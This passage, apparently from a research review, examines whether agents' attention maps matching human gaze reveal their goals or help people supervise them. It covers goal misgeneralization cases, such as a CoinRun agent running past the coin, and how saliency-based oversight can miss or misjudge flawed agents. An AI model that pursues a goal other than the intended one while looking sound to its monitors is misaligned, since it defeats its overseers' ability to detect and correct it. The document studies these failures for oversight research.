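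A model can also produce a similar map through a different process. When the object being searched for was absent, the order of the models' points matched the order of human fixations barely better than a random order did. Qwen often concluded that the object was absent before listing places where it might have been, while a person has to look at those places to find out.

### Swapping two actions leaves the map unchanged

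For a game-playing agent, we can prove that a map doesn't determine the goal. Guo and colleagues blurred a patch of the frame and scored it by half the squared length of the resulting change in the network's vector of raw action scores. Because the length of a vector doesn't include its direction, the score measures how much the patch matters but not which action it favours.

Suppose an agent can move towards a ball or away from it. With the ball visible, the raw scores for these actions are 2 and 0, respectively, so the agent moves towards the ball with a probability of 88 percent. Blurring the ball changes both scores to 1, which makes the two actions equally likely. The scores change by −1 and +1, so the saliency of the ball is ½(1 + 1) = 1.

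A copy of this network with its two outputs swapped gives scores of (0, 2) when the ball is visible, so it moves away from the ball with a probability of 88 percent. Blurring the ball again gives (1, 1), which changes the scores by +1 and −1. The saliency is again 1, even though the original agent hits the ball and the copy avoids it.

The same holds for every patch of every frame and for any number of actions. If u and u′ are the scores before and after the blur, and P is any reordering of the actions, then

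½‖Pu − Pu′‖² = ½‖P(u − u′)‖² = ½‖u − u′‖²,

because reordering the entries of a vector doesn't change its length. The two agents have identical maps, so their correlation with human gaze and their KL divergence from it are identical too. For choosing between these two agents, the likelihood ratio of any gaze agreement score is exactly 1.

Activation maps and attention weights don't distinguish the two agents either, because they come from earlier layers, which the networks share. A gradient map of the chosen action is also the same for both, because the calculation that produces the score for "towards" in one network produces the score for "away" in the other. A map that kept the sign of the change for a particular action would separate them, since seeing the ball raises the score for "towards" by 1 in the first agent and lowers it by 1 in the second. But human gaze wouldn't help a reviewer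 interpret the signed map, because people look at things they want to reach and things they want to avoid, and an eye tracker records both in the same way.

The proof shows only that a matching attention map can't rule out the opposite goal. Training would rarely produce an exact copy of an agent with its outputs swapped. An agent that learned to avoid the ball might not need to track it as precisely, so its map might differ. The Ms. Pac-Man agents that attended to the nearest ghost, as a person would, and then ran into it were presumably playing badly, but an agent trying to get caught could have had the same maps.

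*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a real network with a related error. The network had learned to predict the reward in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal block. A saliency map led the researchers to suspect that it had learned a different rule, so they changed the grid. When they removed the goal block, the network predicted the full reward, as if the agent had reached it. When they added a second block and the agent reached one of the two, the network predicted no reward. It had apparently learned to reward the absence of visible goal blocks, because in training the agent covered the block when it arrived. An agent that followed this reward would have a reason to destroy the goal block. The saliency map suggested what to test, but only the changes to the grid revealed what the network rewarded.

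### The agent that ran past the coin

Goals that coincide during training are a more realistic worry than exactly opposite ones. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an example using CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin, the only source of reward, was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end.

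This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its abilities but used them for the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, since otherwise it might have failed for lack of ability. Their definition concerns behaviour and doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally.

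Better perception doesn't necessarily fix this kind of failure. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that if an agent plans with a wrong idea of what is rewarded, improving its predictions of the world can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. If gaze training only helped a CoinRun agent notice enemies and gaps, the agent might run past the coin more reliably.

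Would the agent's attention have revealed the problem? In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already examined a similar agent, also trained with the coin at the end of every level. They traced the agent's estimate of its chance of success back to features in a middle layer, one of which detected coins. In one frame, a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall raised the estimate from 95 to 98 percent, apparently because the network mistook it for a coin.

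This fits an agent trying to get the coin or one trying to reach the end of the level, though a reviewer could easily conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin. Because the coin is always at the end, an agent trying to reach the end can use it as a sign that it is nearly there. Hilton and colleagues tested their reading of the hazard features by editing the network. When they edited it so that it could not detect buzzsaws, the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent. They did no such test for the coin. They also suspect that a network develops clear features only for things that vary in training, and the position of the coin relative to the end never varied.

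Langosco and colleagues examined their agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and helps train the policy. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. In gradient maps, the end wall was at least as prominent as the coin. The researchers found the sign of the gradients hard to interpret, since even a buzzsaw sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

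This was a useful warning, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the wall because the wall was the most prominent object. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent got there, it walked through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to value the wall. A map of the critic therefore doesn't show what the policy is pursuing. A map of the policy could hardly show this goal either, because "right" is a direction and there is nothing on the screen to highlight.

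A map can generally distinguish two goals only where they require different information. An agent pursuing the coin and an agent trying to reach the end both need to see the enemies, gaps and platforms. On ordinary levels, their maps are likely to differ only in the last moments, when the coin comes into view. An expert's gaze would probably match both agents about equally well until then, and perhaps afterwards too, because the coin is beside the wall.

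Sometimes the two goals involve exactly the same pixels. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had mostly learned to pursue colour. During training, a person looking for the line and an agent looking for anything yellow would attend to the same spot. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that an apparent preference for shape can also depend on which colour channel a network happens to use to detect its goal. A heatmap shows where the network gets its information but not which property of the object it uses.

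An agent can also watch the right thing while pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe one that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order alongside a partner that always did so. When they replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and was penalised repeatedly. An agent with the intended goal would also have watched the partner during training, because following it was the easiest way to find the order. The useful difference would have been whether the agent attended to its own reward, which it needed to do only once the partner was wrong.

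### How much a matching map should count

Likelihood ratios also show how much a reviewer could learn about a CoinRun agent. If the reviewer starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to be pursuing the coin or the end of the level, the odds afterwards equal the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3, for example, means odds of 3 to 1, or a 75 percent chance that the agent is pursuing the coin.

The probabilities in the table below are made up, except for one. The table assumes that an agent with no interest in the coin still gets it 55.5 percent of the time, because the coin is often on the way. This figure comes from *CoinRun* (2023), which reports that a baseline agent got the moved coin in 55.50 percent of levels. A standard agent got it in 59.13 percent, which is only slightly higher and so is weak evidence that it was trying to get the coin even some of the time.

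| What the reviewer sees | Probability if it wants the coin | Probability if it wants the end | Likelihood ratio | Chance it wants the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map matches expert gaze, coin at the end | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Map matches expert gaze, coin moved | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 75% |
| Map doesn't match, coin moved | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 13% |
| Agent gets the moved coin once | 0.95 | 0.555 | 1.7 | 63% |
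| Agent gets the moved coin ten times out of ten | 0.60 | 0.003 | 216 | 99.5% |

On levels like those in training, a match is almost no evidence that an agent has the right goal, even though most agents with the right goal have one. Checking more frames of the same kind won't help much, because an agent whose map matches in one frame will probably match in the next for the same reason. Moving the coin makes the map informative, and a mismatch is then stronger evidence than a match. But once someone has moved the coin, they can also let the agent play and see what it does. If it reaches the coin ten times in a row, it almost certainly has the right goal, though a single success is weak evidence.

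*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses this kind of intervention in its definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. The standard CoinRun agent would behave the same way if someone guaranteed it the coin, so it did not intend to get it. An agent trained with coins in many places changes its route when the coin moves, so by this definition it did intend to get the coin.

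Langosco and colleagues also infer goals from behaviour in a way that uses likelihoods. For a goal R and an observed path τ, the probability of the goal given the path is proportional to

P(τ | R) · P(R).

They also compare how probable the path is for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it is for a system following arbitrary fixed rules. In a test on artificial paths in a small grid, paths that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 99.99 percent probability of coming from an agent with a goal. The probability was only 7 percent for paths from a system that got lost when its starting point changed. The method therefore distinguished pursuing the wrong goal from failing to pursue any. The researchers warn that it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, partly because someone has to list the possible goals and say how likely each one is.

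Maps could still be useful where testing the agent is dangerous or expensive. If a recording shows a coin in an unusual place, and people look at it but the agent's map doesn't highlight it, a reviewer has a reason to investigate before letting the agent act. The strength of that reason depends on the first two columns of probabilities, which would have to come from experiments.

None of the studies reviewed here tested whether gaze agreement predicts an agent's goal. Guo and colleagues compared gaze agreement with the game score, which can't distinguish two goals that earn the same score. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. Researchers could train agents with different shares of such levels, measure their gaze agreement on ordinary levels, and test whether it predicts which agents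 pursue the coin when it is moved. These agents would be easy to make. Researchers should also check whether human gaze predicts this any better than the agent's saliency on the coin, which can be measured without an eye tracker.

### People with the same goal can look in different places

Looking at different things doesn't necessarily mean pursuing different goals, either. In Bylinskii and colleagues' data, people who viewed the same photograph didn't look at exactly the same things. Equipment also affects where people look. Ishida and colleagues' participants watched the gripper more when they controlled a distant arm, even though the task was the same.

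Even one person's gaze can vary from day to day. Henderson and colleagues trained a separate program for each participant to tell four tasks apart. When they tested the programs two days after training, accuracy fell from about 75 to 68 percent. The difference between searching and memorizing was reliable across days for only eight of the 12 participants.

Agents trained on the same reward can also differ, as Guo and colleagues' Breakout agents did when their discount factors varied. All of these agents were trying only to score points, although one could say that their goals were slightly different.

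A reviewer therefore needs to know how much agreement to expect from an agent that shares the person's goal. In Zhang's pictures without the object, Gemma's maps correlated at 0.40 with the gaze of people searching when Gemma was also told to search. Qwen's maps correlated at 0.35 with the same people's gaze when Qwen was told to memorize the picture. A reviewer who saw only one of these numbers would have little idea which instruction the model had received.

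## Does human-like attention help people oversee an agent?

An attention map might help people supervise an agent even if it can't identify the agent's goal. Supervisors may need to predict what the agent will do, notice that it is flawed, work out why it failed, or decide how far to trust it. A map could help with some of these tasks but not others.

Researchers can check whether people's predictions are correct and whether they have identified the right flaws and causes. Trust is harder to judge because people can say they trust an agent without relying on it, and more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. Most of the evidence also concerns ordinary saliency maps, not maps made more human-like through training.

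### A flaw in plain sight

Greydanus and colleagues tested their perturbation maps on people as well as on agents. They trained agents to copy a strong Breakout-playing program and added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame. For one agent, the pixels showed which action the program was most likely to take, so the agent could succeed by reading them and ignoring the game. A control agent got random pixels instead. Both agents scored at least as well as people, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

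They then showed videos of the two agents to 31 students. The students answered questions about the agents, watched the same videos with saliency maps, and answered again.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent that relied on the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The students also said what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Without maps, 67.7 percent thought the flawed agent used the ball. With maps, 67.7 percent correctly chose the hint pixels.

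The maps seem to have helped, but the number of students who picked the right agent rose only from 11 to 18, and 13 still didn't pick it. If seven students switched to the right answer and nobody switched away from it, a change that one-sided would happen by chance about one time in 64. If students switched in both directions, the evidence is weaker. Everyone also saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing alone may have helped a little.

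Few flaws would be easier to find than this one. The hint pixels were visible in every frame, away from the ball, paddle and bricks, and had no role in the game, so anyone who saw the map light up there could tell something was wrong. If an agent had used the ball wrongly, its map might have looked normal. The students also had a sound agent for comparison, which a supervisor often lacks.

### Flaws that nobody mentioned

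In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when people don't know what to look for. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Some of the classifiers relied on an irrelevant cue that the researchers had added to training images. The researchers warned only one of two groups about such cues.

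Participants saw the classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three explanations. One was a saliency map. Another scored how much a prediction depended on a concept someone had chosen to test, such as floppy ears. The third listed the training images that most influenced the prediction. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

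| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who got no warning, saliency maps lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people didn't clearly reject the model. The maps therefore seem unlikely to stop someone from using a flawed model, though a one-point drop might be enough to make a careful person investigate. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores gave the flawed model a median rating below 3, and concept scores work only if someone already suspects the right concept.

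The researchers' tests on X-rays suggest why unknown flaws are hard to find. The researchers trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and some of these models learned to rely on a hospital tag in the picture. A saliency map can reveal this only if the reviewer opens an X-ray that has the tag. Even then, the maps could mislead. Each map was scored on how well it matched an ideal map marking only the tag, with 1 meaning a match. Models that relied on the tag averaged 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the saliency method, but sound models that didn't use the tag still averaged 0.46 to 0.61. When the cue was a blurred background, the maps of models that relied on it scored only 0.13 to 0.21 against the corresponding ideal.

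An automatic comparison with human gaze could flag the tag even if no one suspected it, because a radiologist has little reason to look there. But it would probably also raise false alarms about the sound models and miss the blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more optimistically, that some explanation methods can detect unknown cues. Its proposed score rates only the methods, though, and people could still overlook what a high-scoring method's maps showed.

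Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for image classifiers and similar systems. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The counts total more than 47 because a study could report several results, and they don't measure the size of the effects. The most consistent benefits were in finding bugs and biases. Müller also notes that a map's similarity to regions people had selected was usually a poor predictor of how much the map helped.

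### Predicting what an agent will do

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 124 people without AI training tried to predict an agent's choices in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they guessed which of four objects the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, which the researchers described as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". A second group saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each action, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

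None of the explanations consistently improved people's predictions, and people didn't get better with practice. In three of the decisions, the group that saw both explanations did worst and the group that saw neither did best. Some people who saw both tried to take everything into account, while people without explanations used simple rules, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy.

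At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. We estimate from the published statistics that seeing saliency maps accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in scores, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), and seeing the reward bars for about 5 percent (p = 0.012). This makes sense, because only the bars show what the agent expects to gain. An earlier study of a Pac-Man agent, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), found that saliency maps and plain screenshots were equally helpful for predicting its moves.

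*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) found that saliency maps made people better at predicting an image classifier's mistakes but worse at predicting its correct answers. The proposed explanation is that people normally assume a classifier will give the answer they would give, and a saliency map reminds them that it works differently. If so, a more human-like map could make people worse at anticipating mistakes, because it would give them less reason to doubt that the classifier will answer as they would.

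Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, provide the best evidence for the opposite view. They studied features, patterns of activity inside a model that respond to particular things in an image. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it responded, and one synthetic image designed to activate it. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image.

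The researchers scored each click by the percentage of pixels where the feature's response was no stronger than at the clicked point, rescaled so that an average response scored 50 percent and the strongest scored 100. For example, suppose 70 percent of an image's pixels have an average response or less, and a person clicks a point at the 90th percentile. That is two-thirds of the way from 70 to 100, so the score is two-thirds of the way from 50 to 100, or about 83 percent.

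Colin and colleagues analysed the clicks of 119 people on features from three vision models. One was a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on human judgments of which images look alike.

| Model | Agreement with human similarity judgments | Median click score | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 71.2% | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.1% | 83.9% |
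| DINOv2, aligned | 95.5% | 86.8% | 77.0% |

People were significantly better at locating the aligned model's features than those of DINOv2 or DINOv3, which did not differ significantly from each other. This is direct evidence that a more human-like model can be easier for people to understand, though the aligned model was 7 points less accurate.

The model was aligned with human judgments of similarity, not with human gaze. People can agree that two pictures look alike while looking at different parts of them, and a model can match their judgments without matching their gaze. The aligned features also responded to smaller and more consistent regions, which may explain why people found them more easily. The study did not include a version of DINOv2 trained on meaningless similarity judgments, so the extra training alone might have produced some of this effect. People who can locate a feature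 may still be unable to predict what the model will do with it.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Greydanus and colleagues also used their maps to investigate agents that never played as well as people. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps showed that an agent wasn't tracking the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. In the racing game Enduro, the map marked distant mountains instead of the car the agent needed to avoid.

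The Ms. Pac-Man example is a good argument for looking at mismatches between human gaze and an agent's attention. Any player would watch the ghosts, so the comparison could have raised the same question. But the agent seems to have ignored the ghosts because of its reward. Training its attention map to mark them could have removed the mismatch without giving the agent a reason to avoid them, and the researchers would have had less reason to check the reward.

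These were experts studying their own agents, and there was no comparison group without maps. In interviews that Müller reviews, professional developers also said that maps help them form and test ideas about what a model uses. But some stopped looking once they found an apparent problem in a few examples, so they could miss others.

Different explanations may also reveal different causes. In Anderson and colleagues' study, the agent expected large penalties for attacking its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Only eight participants noticed this error, and all of them had seen the reward bars. The saliency maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying. Of the 15 people who noticed this, 10 had seen the maps, but we would expect seven or eight by chance because half of all participants saw them.

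### More human-like maps, but no better decisions

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, came closer to testing whether human-like attention helps people supervise a model. Participants judged alone whether 18 pictures of faces were real or computer-generated, then judged 18 more with help from AI models. Some of these models had ordinary training, while others had learned to focus on regions that people had deliberately marked as important, rather than regions identified from their gaze.

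The main experiment had 1,260 participants, about 210 for each combination of model and display. They saw the model's decision, a map of its attention, or both. The human-guided models' maps were closer to the regions participants marked, with an average squared error of 0.13 compared with 0.24, but another measure of similarity hardly changed.

People were right about 56 percent of the time without help. Maps made almost no difference, whether they came from ordinary or human-guided models and whether or not people also saw the decision. Showing only the decision raised accuracy to 59 percent, or 61 percent if it came from a human-guided model. The human-guided models were more accurate themselves (about 60 percent compared with 50), which probably explains their advantage.

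Adding a map to the decision generally made people agree with the model more, but it also made them less accurate. We can work out what must have happened. Let W be the share of pictures on which the model is wrong, r the share on which a person accepts a right decision, and w the share on which a person accepts a wrong one. Then agreement is r + w. People are accurate when they accept a right decision or reject a wrong one, so accuracy is r + (W − w). Subtracting one from the other gives

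w = ½(W + agreement − accuracy).

The models and pictures were the same with and without the map, so W stayed the same. With W fixed, w must rise if agreement rises and accuracy falls. People who saw the map as well as the decision therefore accepted more of the model's mistakes.

The problem affected both kinds of map, so this doesn't show that human-like maps are worse than others. The researchers also combined the maps of ten models into a ten-second animation, which may have been hard to interpret. And a model that is right 60 percent of the time can't help people much. The result is still evidence against the assumption that people will make better decisions when a model's attention looks more like their own.

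### Do human-like maps increase trust?

Papers on gaze training often present human-like attention maps as a benefit to users. Pani and Yang write that their maps enhance trust in robots. Their evidence is pictures of the robot's attention and a measure of its overlap with human gaze, neither of which measures trust. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call their agents highly interpretable and illustrate this with two driving scenes, one in which the car is waiting at a traffic light to turn left and one in which it has to give way to a cyclist. The gaze-trained agent's map marks the relevant parts of the road more clearly than the ordinary agent's, but the researchers didn't test whether the maps helped anyone.

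*Taking a HINT* (2019) introduced HINT, a method of training models on human attention maps, and tested its effect on people's trust. Forty-two online workers compared an ordinary captioning model with one trained using HINT. They saw the same correct caption from both, along with maps of what each model had relied on. They found the HINT model more trustworthy in 49.9 percent of 1,000 comparisons and the ordinary one in 33.1 percent.

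Because the captions were identical, the preference must have come from the maps. This is good evidence that human-like maps can increase stated trust, but it doesn't show that the HINT model deserved more trust. Shrestha and colleagues found that HINT's human maps raised accuracy on questions about pictures no more than random numbers did. If the same were true of captions, people would prefer the human-trained model to an equally accurate one because its maps looked better.

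Other studies found smaller effects of maps on trust, or none. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) had people estimate ages with help from a model and measured trust by how close their estimates were to the model's. Faulty maps didn't significantly lower trust, and most people called the maps reasonable even when the maps clearly weren't focused on the face. The results are too imprecise to rule out an effect of about a year on people's estimates.

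*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) found that attention-based explanations didn't improve trust, even in tasks where attention was faithful. *CX-ToM* (2021) measured justified trust, which includes distrusting a model when it is likely to be wrong. People who saw saliency maps did no better than people who saw only the model's answers.

A familiar-looking map could still raise trust in a flawed agent, such as the robot whose map marks the bowl while its movements depend on the sticker. When a person looks at a bowl before reaching, we can usually assume they are reaching for the bowl. A supervisor who assumes the same of the robot will expect it to cope when someone moves the sticker, and may see no need to test it. Müller found evidence for part of this. People tend to infer that a model is right when its map highlights informative areas. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes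 and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports a similar problem with other kinds of explanation, where people tended to be more confident in a wrong answer the more the model explained it.

Telling people how often the model is right may be a simpler way to adjust their trust. In a follow-up by Boyd and colleagues, people saw the decisions of a system that was right 90 percent of the time. They agreed with it 65.4 percent of the time when told its true accuracy, and 62.4 percent when told it was only 60 percent accurate. The difference is small, with 50 people in each group, but people who know the true accuracy at least have some basis for deciding how much to trust the system.

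### Sending reviewers to the mismatches

Reviewing the frames where an agent's saliency map agrees least with human gaze could help supervisors without their having to trust a map because it looks familiar. According to Beylier and colleagues, researchers who use saliency maps to explain game-playing agents typically inspect a few situations from a single agent, so a better way to choose those situations could be valuable even if the maps are imperfect.

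Suppose an agent produces 10,000 frames, 100 of which come just before a failure, and a reviewer has time to check 500. A random sample would contain about five of the pre-failure frames. The reviewer could instead check the 500 frames where the agent's attention agrees least with human gaze. If 15 percent of the pre-failure frames are in that group, the reviewer would see 15. But if agreement tends to rise before a failure, the group might contain only 2 percent of them, and the reviewer would see two.

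Guo and colleagues found both patterns before lost lives, depending on the game. They didn't test whether reviewers who saw the mismatched frames found more faults, and neither did the user studies described above. A fair test would give each group of reviewers the same number of frames, chosen by low gaze agreement, at random, or by a signal that is easier to obtain, such as a sudden drop in the agent's predicted reward. It would then count the real faults and false alarms each group reported.

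Mismatches between human gaze and an agent's attention might be most useful when the agent seems to be doing well. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time. As the ball approached, the agent's saliency map marked little except its own paddle, whereas a person would presumably watch the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against one predictable opponent. This wasn't visible in its score, but comparing the map with human gaze could have led a reviewer to those frames. To confirm the problem, the reviewer would still have to change the opponent and see whether the agent started losing.
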